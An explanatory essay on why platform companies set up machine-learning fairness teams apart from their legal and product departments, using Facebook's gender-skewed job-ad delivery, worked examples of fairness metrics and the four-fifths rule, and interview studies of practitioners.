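# Why machine-learning ethics and fairness teams are set up apart from legal and product teams at platform companies

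## What do machine-learning fairness teams at platform companies do?

A machine-learning fairness team is a group of employees whose main job is to find and reduce harm and bias in their company's machine-learning systems, meaning software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some teams use other names, such as ML ethics, responsible AI or accountability. Platform companies have a particular reason to want these teams. Their services connect many users, sellers, creators or advertisers, and algorithms determine who sees what, so bias in one algorithm can affect millions of people, who can't see what others are shown. Some of these companies have set up a separate team, with its own manager, budget and agenda, outside the legal department and the product teams. Others leave the work to their lawyers or product teams.

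### Job advertisements on Facebook

In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to run real job advertisements in several countries. Global Witness explained in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) that it asked only for adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and that it used a campaign objective under which Facebook shows an ad to the people it predicts are most likely to click. Facebook's delivery system then selected who saw each ad. It showed the mechanic ads to men 96 percent of the time and the receptionist ads to women 97 percent of the time, according to the complainants' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*.

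This can happen without anyone at Facebook intending it. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* points to how the system learns from users' clicks. If more men than women have clicked on ads for mechanic jobs, the system will rate the next man as more likely to click than the next woman and show him the ad. Women who never see the ad can't click on it, so the next round of data is even more lopsided.

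On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender, which is prohibited. It held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotyped people and to counteract this, and that Meta had not shown that it met this duty, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The ruling is not legally binding. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, and the institute did not find age discrimination, which the complainants had also alleged, according to Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion about gender that October, and Meta rejected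 that ruling too, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Somebody inside a company has to do the monitoring that the Dutch institute had in mind. Facebook had already been warned in this case. An earlier British test by Global Witness had produced nearly the same result (men made up 96 percent of the people who saw a mechanic ad, and women 95 percent of those who saw one for nursery nurses), and Facebook had replied that it was reviewing the findings. A company can also be the first to suspect its own algorithm. Breeze, a dating-app company, suspected that its algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users, and in 2023 the same Dutch institute decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze must prevent the discrimination, according to de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch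 Breeze case* (2025).

### How to put a number on unfairness

Facebook's ad delivery is a recommender system, a model that chooses and orders what each user sees. Recommender systems also produce news feeds, search results and the suggestions on job boards. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that discrimination law often protects. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an advertiser ticks a box to exclude women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice, such as showing an ad to the people most likely to click on it, disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The European concept of indirect discrimination, which the Dutch institute applied, is similar to disparate impact.

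A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. The simplest ones start from selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets the good in question, here a sight of the ad. The adverse impact ratio puts two such rates together:

adverse impact ratio = selection rate of the worse-off group ÷ selection rate of the better-off group

A ratio of 1 means parity. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women could have seen the mechanic ad, and 960 men and 40 women did. The selection rates are 9.6 percent for men and 0.4 percent for women, so the ratio is about 0.04.

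Other metrics compare error rates between groups, measuring how often the system passes over someone it should have picked or picks someone it should not have. The two kinds of metric can give very different results. Suppose that only 500 of those men and 50 of those women want work as mechanics, and that the system picks exactly these 550 people. It has made no errors about either sex, yet the adverse impact ratio is 0.1. Calculation cannot settle whether that is unfair, because the answer depends on what one thinks a job advertisement is for.

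A careful test can rule out some innocent explanations for a skewed result. Researchers at the University of Southern California compared ads for jobs that required the same qualifications and found that Facebook still delivered them differently to women and men, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), so a difference in qualifications could not explain the skew. Testing can also measure the size of a gap, which may be small. For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2025), Zhang and Kuhn created profiles that were identical except for gender on China's four largest job boards, so any difference in the recommendations had to come from gender. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 percent less, asked for 0.9 percent less experience, and leaned slightly towards stereotypically female content, such as requests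 for patience or beauty.

Companies also use metrics to steer a system. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it. If men are over-represented, the system adjusts its bids for advertising slots to slow delivery to men or speed it up to women, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes. The settlement counts impressions, so ten showings to one woman count the same as one showing to each of ten women, and it lets Meta close a gap by showing the ad to fewer people overall. In experiments with real ads, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the disparities but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached. An alternative design in the same study reached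 more people in every group at lower cost.

All of this assumes the company knows who belongs to which group, but often it does not. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer of Meta's system, used estimates of users' race and ethnicity.

### The ordinary work of a fairness team

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer give the fullest account of the daily work in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). They interviewed 26 US-based practitioners at eight technology companies, three of them social media firms. They did not seek out legal or policy staff, so their findings about other departments largely reflect the fairness teams' view.

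Teams start by finding out which models the company has. They try to record each model's inputs, the data behind it, where the company uses it and who owns it. Several interviewees found this surprisingly hard, because the documentation was poor or because the original developers had left and no one understood the whole model. Teams then rank the models by risk, since they cannot examine them all. They may prioritise products with very many users, or models whose outputs feed many other decisions. Some teams also take on small, easy problems to show quick results, and a crisis, such as an election or a bad news story, can change the ranking completely.

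The next step is measurement, which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) calls fairness testing. Teams check whether a system produces systematically different outcomes for different groups, and look for the source of the difference in the data, the model or the way people use the system. A global company may have hundreds of groups to compare. One engineer whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had worked on summary figures, such as the variance in performance across all the groups, because no human could scan the full list. Where the company held no demographic data, some teams split users by language, region or zip code instead.

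Fairness teams propose fixes for the problems they find but seldom have the power to implement them, so they put a lot of effort into making fixes easy for others to adopt. They build filters for harmful content that any product can use. They also add fairness metrics to the company's A/B testing platform, which engineers use to try two versions of a feature on different users. Engineers can then see the effect on fairness beside the effect on clicks. Fairness teams also run workshops on past failures and on what the metrics mean. Even so, one interviewee said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

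At the better-organised companies, the team also takes part in launch reviews, which a product must pass before release. The product team submits a risk assessment and its test results. Reviewers and senior managers read them, sometimes checking for cherry-picked data, and decide which fixes must be made before release and which can wait. One participant described the process as one more review alongside those for privacy, accessibility and security.

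Twitter's fairness team is now best known for its study of the company's image-cropping algorithm. An undated advertisement for the team's director, *Director, ML Ethics Transparency and Accountability (META)*, describes similar work to that above. The duties include setting standard methods for responsible development, designing remedies for bias, educating colleagues and hiring. The director would also have the difficult task of leading the team "while balancing fairness considerations with business requirements".

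Little of this existed as a profession before the late 2010s. Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, found that most technology companies began actively working on responsible AI in 2018. In the early studies, the work depended on individual advocates. Developers came across biases by accident or reacted to press reports, and many had never tested for fairness. Some were told to respond to public calamities and, ideally, prevent them, but not to look for harm. Studies from 2023 onwards describe named jobs, in-house testing procedures and, at some firms, documentation targets that count towards an employee's performance review. The direction of the change is hard to doubt, but part of the change may come from the samples, because different researchers talked to different firms in the two periods, mostly in the US and Europe.

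### What the other departments are there for

A product team consists of the managers, engineers and designers who build a feature and are responsible for its results. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, its goals typically run from two weeks to three months and concern things like shipping on time, revenue and market share. The legal team consists of the company's own lawyers, who advise on what the law allows and on the risk of lawsuits and regulatory action. Compliance staff check that the company follows the rules that apply to it; some companies keep them within legal and others make them independent. Trust and safety teams enforce the platform's rules on content and conduct, for instance by removing threats or suspending fraudsters' accounts. These roles overlap, as some people with "trust and safety" in their title do fairness work, and legal and policy staff often decide which products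 count as high-risk and so get the closest review.

Staff in each of these roles would see the mechanic ad differently. A product manager who watches clicks may see delivery that goes 96 percent to men as a success, since the system has found people who click. A trust and safety reviewer would find nothing to remove, because Global Witness had used neutral wording and pictures. A compliance officer could confirm that advertisers were unable to target job ads by gender, which is how Meta's spokesperson responded to the findings, according to Dotto's CNN report *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. But the complaint was about what the algorithm did after the advertiser had finished. A lawyer would recognise the legal problem at once, but only if somebody had first broken down the audience by sex. None of these people would be doing their job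 badly, because their managers don't ordinarily ask them to compare groups, though a company could change that.

### Three things "separate" can mean

The most visible part of a team's independence is whom it reports to. Twitter's META team was separate from legal and from any one product, but it belonged to Cortex, a group within the company's engineering organisation. Several of the teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied also belonged to machine-learning infrastructure or internal tooling groups.

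Twitter wanted its director to help choose the problems to work on. But many of the practitioners interviewed could examine only products whose owners let them, and one recalled spending much of the early period looking for willing colleagues. In practice, product owners decide what a team in that position works on, even though it has its own manager.

Twitter listed discussing trade-offs with senior leadership among the director's duties, but not the right to block a release. Most of the interviewees also lacked the authority to stop a launch, and not all of them wanted it: one thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. However, *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, warns that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility for responsible AI but no authority over it. Of the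 12 experts on the review's panel, 11 favoured some mixture of central and distributed management. These are opinions, many of them from outside platform companies, but they suggest that asking only whether a team should be separate is too simple.

### The case for separation

The argument for a separate team rests on three claims. The first is that finding a skew like Facebook's takes statistics, knowledge of how the models work and some grasp of how discrimination operates in society, a combination that lawyers and product teams usually lack. The second is that the search for harm has to start while a product's objective and data can still be changed, and lawyers tend to arrive when the product is nearly finished. The third is that people who look for harm must be free to report bad news, which is difficult if the news delays their own manager's launch or gives a future plaintiff something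 to quote. Each claim could be true without the others, and they do not all support the same remedy. If skills were the only thing missing, a company could hire the right people into its product teams without setting up a separate team.

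## What skills does the work need that lawyers and product teams lack?

A moderation model, for example, estimates how likely a post is to break the platform's rules and limits the spread of posts it rates as risky. A company lawyer would ask whether the model is lawful and what a lawsuit or investigation could cost. A product manager would ask whether it improves the team's target metric, such as the share of views that go to abusive posts. A fairness analyst would ask who the model makes worse off, by how much and why.

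### The same errors, counted in different ways

Suppose the model reviews 1,000 harmless posts in each of two dialects, A and B, and wrongly limits 100 in A and 50 in B. It leaves alone 90 percent of the posts in A and 95 percent in B, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so the model passes. But its error rate is 10 percent for dialect A, twice the 5 percent for dialect B.

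The ratio looks acceptable because it compares the shares of harmless posts that the model leaves alone, and those shares are high for both groups. If *a* and *b* are the error rates of the worse-off and better-off groups, the ratio is (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*). With *b* at 5 percent, *a* has to pass 24 percent before the ratio drops below 0.8. With *b* at 1 percent, one group could have twenty times the other's error rate and the model would still pass. If a different model picks 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of another for job interviews, the ratio is 0.5 and the model fails. The two percentages are the same as before, but the ratio now compares the people the model picks instead of those it leaves alone.

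The product manager's dashboard may show even less. If dialect A accounts for a tenth of all harmless posts, the overall error rate is 5.5 percent, and closing the gap by cutting dialect A's error rate from 10 percent to 5 would lower the overall rate to 5 percent. The team could get the same improvement by cutting dialect B's error rate from 5 percent to about 4.4 percent, which would widen the gap.

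The analyst needs some ordinary statistics. With 1,000 posts in each group, the difference between error rates of 10 and 5 percent is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. With 100 posts in each group, 10 errors against 5 could easily be luck, and anyone who compares hundreds of groups that small will find many such differences. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who were building recommender systems at seven big technology companies in 2022. Some of them had thousands of user groups to consider and too little data to compare them properly.

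Explaining the gap takes other skills. Perhaps the people who labelled the training posts misread dialect A, or the training data held too few examples of it, or a friendly word in A looks like an insult in B. Each cause needs a different fix, and somebody who knows the dialect is more likely to tell them apart. The labellers may not point out the problem. Deng and colleagues report that labellers often lack the training to spot fairness problems and have few ways to object to guidelines that may contain bias. Knowledge of the dialect matters even before the counting starts, because somebody has to decide which posts were harmless.

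### How a hiring rule ended up in fairness software

The four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines on how employers select staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the selection rate for "any race, sex, or ethnic group" should generally be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The rule was not written for content moderation, and its list of characteristics does not include dialect. It also applies to employers choosing a few people from many applicants, whereas a moderation filter takes no action on most posts.

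The four-fifths rule, one element of discrimination law, spread partly through the work of computer scientists. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how researchers turned the rule into a general formula and named it "disparate impact". Developers then built the formula into popular fairness toolkits, so engineers can now apply it to any model. Watkins and colleagues call this epistemic trespassing, meaning that experts in one field make judgements in another without knowing what they have left out. If a product team takes a pass on such a test as evidence that the law is satisfied, the test can be worse than no test.

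The guidelines may be rescinded. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Rescission would not change the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), though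 the law firm expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court.

An engineer who took the 0.8 threshold from a toolkit might notice none of this. An employment lawyer could hardly miss it.

### Much of what platforms rank falls outside discrimination law

*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) concludes that bias in advertising and recommendation algorithms, although it may be immoral, is generally not illegal in the US. The paper explains that US discrimination law covers particular areas of life, such as employment, housing and credit, and that the Constitution mainly restrains the government. Where legislators have passed no law against discrimination by private companies, people therefore have little legal recourse. After the news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that advertisers could exclude Facebook users by "ethnic affinity", the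 lawsuits and the federal housing department's charges concerned only ads for housing, jobs and credit. Facebook restricted demographic targeting for those ads but not for others.

The same act can therefore be lawful on one platform and unlawful on another. As Yan and colleagues point out, US law forbids racial discrimination in job recommendations but not in dating recommendations. The rules also differ by country. The Dutch institute required the dating app Breeze to prevent discrimination against dark-skinned users. American law doesn't settle whether a company with users in both countries should apply the Dutch standard everywhere, so the company has to decide.

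The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed found these unregulated cases harder than the regulated ones. Some of the characteristics they worried about, such as a creator's existing popularity, have no legal protection anywhere, but a recommender that favours popular videos can shut out newcomers. One engineer wanted to rank some products lower because government subsidies had made them artificially cheap. Another had to balance the treatment of different groups of job seekers in one region while checking that advertisers in several regions followed different local rules. These aims did not always conflict, but there was not enough time to pursue them all, so somebody had to prioritise them.

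In the moderation example, a US lawyer would struggle to find a discrimination statute that covers a post getting too few views. The lawyer may correctly conclude that the company is allowed to do this, which completes the legal work but doesn't help the company decide whether a doubled error rate is acceptable.

### Legal doctrine and fairness metrics fit badly

Fairness researchers borrowed many terms from US law, and Xiang and Raji show how much their meanings changed. In machine-learning papers, disparate treatment often means that a model uses a protected characteristic as an input, whereas the key legal question is whether somebody intended to discriminate, and an algorithm has no intentions of its own. Disparate impact often means that outcomes differ between groups, but in law showing that difference is only the first step. The defendant can then justify the practice, and even a justified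 practice can be unlawful if the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory one would serve the same business purpose. No single ratio can replace this process, because the last two steps concern reasons and alternatives.

The repair can also create a legal problem. An engineer might close the gap between the dialects by requiring stronger evidence before the model limits a post in dialect A, but that would treat posts differently according to the group they came from. Xiang and Raji discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case that arose after the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion test because no black candidate would have been promoted. The Court found that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Some scholars inferred that the law might forbid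 companies to correct an algorithm's results afterwards. Others read the case narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the test, and users of an algorithm usually have not made a similar investment. A fairness analyst should at least know about this dispute before proposing the repair.

Lawyers and officials also make statistical mistakes. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. Xiang and Raji object that leaving out such inputs does not prove that an algorithm has no causal connection with a disparity. A statistician would make the same objection to a product team that assumed deleting the "sex" column had solved the problem.

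Later work suggests that the mismatch persists. *Spatial Fairness* (2024), a review of methods for finding unfairness between places, warns that many definitions from fairness research will not survive legal scrutiny. It describes two proposed tests, one for decisions based on distance (such as a shop's vouchers for nearby customers) and one for decisions based on zones. Both use only location data and leave out the characteristics that the law protects.

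Even a team that ignored the law would have to choose a definition of fairness. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites a survey that found 20 definitions for models that make yes-or-no decisions, some of which cannot be satisfied at the same time. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that rated the risk that criminal defendants would reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as others. But COMPAS was also calibrated, which means, roughly, that a given score corresponded to the same risk in both groups. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that a tool cannot have both calibration and equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates and its predictions are imperfect.

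The moderation example can show why if we add harmful posts, 500 in dialect A and 250 in dialect B. If the model catches 80 percent of them in each dialect, it correctly limits 400 posts in A and 200 in B. Including the harmless posts it limits by mistake, the totals are 500 and 250, so 80 percent of the limited posts in each dialect were harmful. The product team can truthfully say that the model's decisions are equally reliable for both groups, and the fairness analyst can truthfully say that a harmless writer in A runs twice the risk of being limited. Better evidence might settle the argument, because the claim of equal reliability would fail if the reviewers who judged the 500 posts in A harmful had misread the dialect.

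People disagree about which standard matters most, and *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* notes that they tend to find a system fairer when it gives them what they want. It suggests that the choice may come down to a shifting compromise with the people affected, and that these talks suffer when participants do not understand the technical definitions. So someone has to explain the definitions in plain language. Disciplines also use the word "fairness" differently. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) offers a guide to these vocabularies and points out that fairness often concerns both outcomes and processes. In moderation, a lawyer may care less about the two error rates than about whether the platform tells writers it has limited their posts and lets them appeal. Notice and appeal are a serious answer to the problem, but a team of statisticians might never think of them.

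### Measuring without knowing who belongs to which group

At the companies Yan and colleagues studied, lawyers reviewed requests for data and told engineers which characteristics regulation or company policy barred them from using. Lawyers have good reason to be careful, since a database of users' race or religion can do great harm if it is leaked or misused. But a rule against using a sensitive attribute as a model input need not prevent engineers from using it to test the model. Xiang and Raji regard the need for such data in measurement as mathematically proven but much harder to argue for in legal terms.

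Not every engineer understands that removing a sensitive attribute from the data may not remove bias, either. Deng and colleagues review interviews in which practitioners tried to reduce bias by removing sex from the data. The model can often infer much of the missing information from other data, such as a user's job history or past clicks, and the analyst can no longer check whether its results differ by sex.

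Companies that lack the data use substitutes, which make their measurements less accurate. Suppose a company estimates each writer's dialect with software that is wrong one time in five, so that a fifth of the posts labeled A belong to B and a fifth of those labeled B belong to A. If the moderation model's true error rates are 10 percent for A and 5 percent for B, the analyst will measure 9 and 6 percent, and a twofold gap will look like a 1.5-fold one. If the software makes most of its mistakes on posts that the moderation model also misreads, the distortion could be larger, or it could make the gap look bigger than it is.

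A platform usually knows which language a person has chosen, so it can easily split users by language and check whether a model works worse in Tagalog than in English. This method cannot separate speakers of two English dialects, or women from men.

Region and postcode help reveal differences between groups only to the extent that the groups live apart. For example, dialect A might account for 30 percent of harmless posts in one region and 10 percent in another. If the error rate in both regions is 10 percent for dialect A and 5 percent for other harmless posts, the regional error rates are 6.5 and 5.5 percent, a difference that few people would investigate. Postcodes would have been almost useless for the mechanic ads on Facebook, since men and women live in the same places. The tests that *Spatial Fairness* criticises have another weakness, because a company could equalise its results between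 regions without reducing the gap between ethnic groups inside each region.

A company can also measure how unevenly a good or a harm is spread across individuals, without grouping them, such as by the share of all views that goes to the top 1 percent of creators. This suits the problem of popular videos crowding out new ones, but it does not show what the people who lose out have in common. Two models might each wrongly limit 150 of the 2,000 harmless posts, one at random and one mostly in dialect A, and a count of errors per post would be the same for both. Another approach, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. It needs a measure of how similar any two people are, which Yan and colleagues note is often impossible to obtain. A measure based on vocabulary might rate posts in the two dialects as very different, and the model could then treat them differently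 and still meet the requirement.

The practical skill is knowing which harms each substitute for sensitive data hides. Lawyers can also help by working out conditions under which a small group of analysts may hold the sensitive data only for testing. If the fairness team simply demands the data, or the legal team simply refuses it, the company has to guess at the harms.

### What researchers have learned about the people who do this work

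No single profession teaches all of these skills. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), Rismani and Moon set out to list the roles in the field and the skills, knowledge and attitudes each requires. According to Deng and colleagues, they drew on interviews with industry experts and identified roles in technical research, data science, engineering, policy, design, social science and management. A large company might fill all of these roles, but a product team of ten people could not.

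Even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked enough expertise or training, according to more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Many of those who wanted to use fairness toolkits could not tell important metrics apart. In a 2023 study by Balayn and others, many practitioners ran every metric in the toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant or whether they suited the case, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. Generative AI has widened the skills gap, because a chatbot can produce an almost endless range of answers and it is often unclear whom a bad one affects. Fairness teams therefore can't be assumed to have skills that their colleagues lack, and this makes it more valuable to have a few people who understand the methods.

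Other failures happen between departments. Deng and colleagues repeatedly found that engineers struggle to present the results of a fairness audit to managers and compliance staff, and that people trained in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into something an engineer can build. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), an earlier study led by Deng, used interviews and workshops to find out how people cope. Some brought colleagues from different departments together and taught them enough of each other's subjects to cooperate, which the study calls bridging. They also added fairness work to existing company routines, for instance by including fairness questions in a privacy review. Bridging took a lot of work and earned little credit, because many of the people who did it had other full-time jobs.

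Giving a dedicated team the job of bridging may not solve this problem. All 11 people interviewed by Yan and colleagues worked at companies with a fairness team, and communication was still difficult. One engineer had colleagues from psychology and communication who used unfamiliar terms. Another was puzzled by "inductive bias", a phrase from machine learning itself, so the social scientists were not the only source of confusion. Fairness teams sometimes commented on designs that the engineers had already replaced, or pointed out problems that the engineers agreed were real but could not fix. The sample is small and contains only people who build the systems, and their colleagues on the fairness teams might describe these exchanges differently.

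### Could legal or product simply hire the missing people?

Lawyers know that the four-fifths rule is not a general test of fairness, that a correction can itself be discriminatory, and that the law protects men as well as women. Engineers found lawyers' guidance clearer than the fairness team's, and product teams usually comply when company lawyers forbid something. Companies also take a metric more seriously if a judge or regulator would accept it as evidence, and lawyers are best placed to predict whether one would.

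Product engineers know the system, and for a recommender that knowledge is hard to replace. An analyst can test a model that predicts loan defaults on old records, but testing a recommender requires some idea of how users will react to what they see. Engineers form that idea by watching the system for years. In a typical project, the people Yan and colleagues interviewed wrote more than five new metrics for the product. They called their early attempts "intuition-based" and expected to revise them, but an outsider with a standard toolkit might not have done better.

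Legal and product departments could also hire people with these skills, or their existing staff could learn them, so a separate team is not the only place for such people. A general counsel can employ statisticians, as banks do in their compliance departments, and a product manager can hire a linguist. Deng and colleagues describe companies where people learn the work from mentors and through internal networks.

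There is a narrower argument for a central team. A platform company may have dozens of product teams, and few of them need a full-time expert on dialects or causal inference, though all of them might need one for a month. It therefore makes sense to employ these experts centrally and lend them out, which also lets them carry lessons from one product to the next. But in Yan and colleagues' study, half of the interviewees had trouble reusing fairness metrics that colleagues had developed earlier, because nobody had written down what the old code was for. Their companies already had fairness teams, so a central group would also need to keep records of earlier work that others can use.

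Such a group could sit in the legal department, in engineering or on its own. The need for expertise is no reason to prefer one of these, except that each department tends to give its specialists the questions it already cares about. A statistician in legal may spend the year estimating exposure to lawsuits, and one in a product team may spend it raising the team's target metric. The engineers in Yan and colleagues' study were formally responsible for fairness and said they cared about it, yet none spent more than a tenth of the working week on it. One explained that other metrics counted for more in the organisation, which more training in statistics would not have changed.

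## Who gets involved early enough to prevent harm?

An engineer who can give fairness half a day a week has little time to look for problems before somebody complains. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's META team for about three months, argued in 2021 that running a whole company this way was short-sighted. In Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, Chowdhury described the industry's usual practice as firefighting, in which a company discovers a harm after release, fixes it and waits for the next one. Chowdhury said that building the means to find harms beforehand takes "a huge push", but that within a year or two the team has fewer small emergencies and more interesting work.

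Whether a new system saves staff time overall depends on how often problems arise. Suppose it takes 2,000 hours to build and cuts the work on each problem from 400 hours to 100. By the seventh problem, it has saved more time than it took to build. A large platform with ten problems a year reaches that point in about eight months, but a company with two a year needs more than three years. This calculation leaves out the harm people suffer in the meantime.

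Chowdhury also argued that a team's purpose determines when it gets involved. Leaders who see responsible machine learning as a way to avoid scrutiny will ask the team to act only when there is a problem, while leaders who see it as a way to set the company apart will pay people to anticipate problems. This argument doesn't require a separate team, and one that leaders created to avoid scrutiny would get involved as late as any other team. Chowdhury did not want META to be the only team at Twitter checking for bias, and planned to give engineers training and tools to assess their own models.

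### Practice in 2019

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found a lot of reactive work, in which people dealt with problems after they arose. Chowdhury was a co-author, so the study and the interview are not independent. In late 2019 the researchers interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations, most of them in the US. Eleven of the 26 worked for companies that sold only to other businesses, so the results are not specific to platforms.

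In the study's terms, a company is reactive if it acts only when outsiders, such as journalists or regulators, push it, and proactive if it looks for problems on its own. An anticipatory company, which the interviewees hoped to see one day, would have standard ways of foreseeing risks. Most interviewees described reactive companies. Bad press was the most common reason to act, and some interviewees used it by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" Eleven people volunteered to do responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

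Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed imagined an ideal future in which companies would require a responsible-AI review before releasing a new feature. At a later workshop, several groups wanted companies to ask first whether they should use AI for the task at all. If the answer was no, these groups wanted the work to stop, with nobody able to overrule the decision. People who choose to work on responsible AI can be expected to want more power for it, but their description of what companies did in 2019 matches the other early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

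Reactive work usually comes late, but it can come early, as when a company rewrites its data plan at the start of a project because a newspaper has just exposed a rival. Work done after the model is built can still be proactive. An example is breaking down the first day's live results by sex, if the company decided in advance to do so.

### Do late fixes cost more?

Some of the people interviewed in 2019 told their managers that dealing with a risk is much cheaper before launch than after. Software engineers have long believed something similar about ordinary defects. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every reference to this belief to a 1981 textbook and related works. They examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that defects took consistently or substantially more effort to fix in later phases.

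That is a good reason not to cite the rule as if it always held, but it doesn't show whether the rule holds for recommender systems. Most of the projects were small, with a typical team of six or seven, and the analysis covered only the period before delivery. Engineers from IBM and Toshiba had reported that, on large projects, a defect cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, though Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the data behind those figures. Most of the defects in the 171 projects were things like faulty logic or documentation mistakes, and probably few resembled the discovery that a model has been predicting the wrong thing.

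Some fairness problems do have good late fixes. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) used more than 11,000 trained models to study how much accuracy a model has to give up to make its error rates more equal between groups. In every case, researchers could reach the best available compromise by adjusting the most accurate model's output after training, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group. Building fairness into the training could do no better. A company using this method would still need to know who belongs to which group, and different cut-offs could raise a disparate treatment problem.

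The timing argument is therefore weak when an engineer can close a gap in error rates at the end of development. It is much stronger when the model has the wrong objective or the company never kept the records that would reveal the harm.

### From the data request to full release

Yan and colleagues give the clearest picture of who is present at each stage. In 2022 they interviewed engineers at companies that each serve more than a billion customers a year. They first asked the engineers to describe a recent project, without mentioning fairness, to see how large a part it played in the work.

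Suppose engineers at a job board plan to train a recommender on past clicks to pick ten openings for each user. At the data stage, they can still decide what the model should predict (a click, an application or a hire) and which records it should learn from. Changing the plan takes a few meetings. If the old system showed mechanic openings to 5,000 men and 100 women, and 5 percent of each clicked, the engineers have clicks from 250 men and five women. With so few clicks from women, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. The job board could show some openings at random for a few weeks to find out more, though its recommendations would be slightly worse in the meantime.

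Engineers, a data team that arranges access, and the lawyers who review the request are involved at this point, usually without the fairness team. The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed also began to guess where unfairness might come from, mostly based on earlier projects.

Next the engineers build the model, largely on their own. All 11 interviewees spent more than half their time building and validating models. During training they can add or drop inputs, or give rare examples more weight, though each change requires another round of training. But if they realise only at this stage that the model should predict applications, which the job board has never recorded, they have to go back and wait for the data.

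Engineers check the model offline before any user sees its results. They run it on old records and search by hand for anything odd. At this stage, they can still retrain the model or adjust its rankings. They may find that it ranks mechanic jobs lower for women, but they can't tell from old records what women would do if it ranked those jobs higher.

The fairness team typically first got involved during live testing, when real users were receiving the new recommendations. At that stage, it is easy to switch off the test or drop one input, but changing the objective means starting again when the product manager already has a launch date in mind. Some women may also have missed job openings they would have wanted, although a small test limits how many.

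After full release, any skew can feed into the next round of training data, as in Facebook's ad delivery. The engineers are on call to keep the system running, but those in the study did not see a fairness problem as the same kind of emergency. They were also wary of applying ready-made fixes from academic research to a live system, because a sharp drop in performance would be "a disaster". The job board can still adjust the rankings or go back to the old model, but neither will make up for the jobs people were never shown.

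### Why the lawyers were there first

The engineers said that lawyers got involved early and the fairness team came in when a product was nearly finished, which is the opposite of the usual account. Most of the engineers could also decide whether to take the fairness team's advice, which they found less clear than the lawyers' guidance. One engineer would normally agree to remove a single input, but wanted "another broader discussion" if the advice meant a lot of work. By the time of live testing, following advice about the objective or the data nearly always takes a lot of work.

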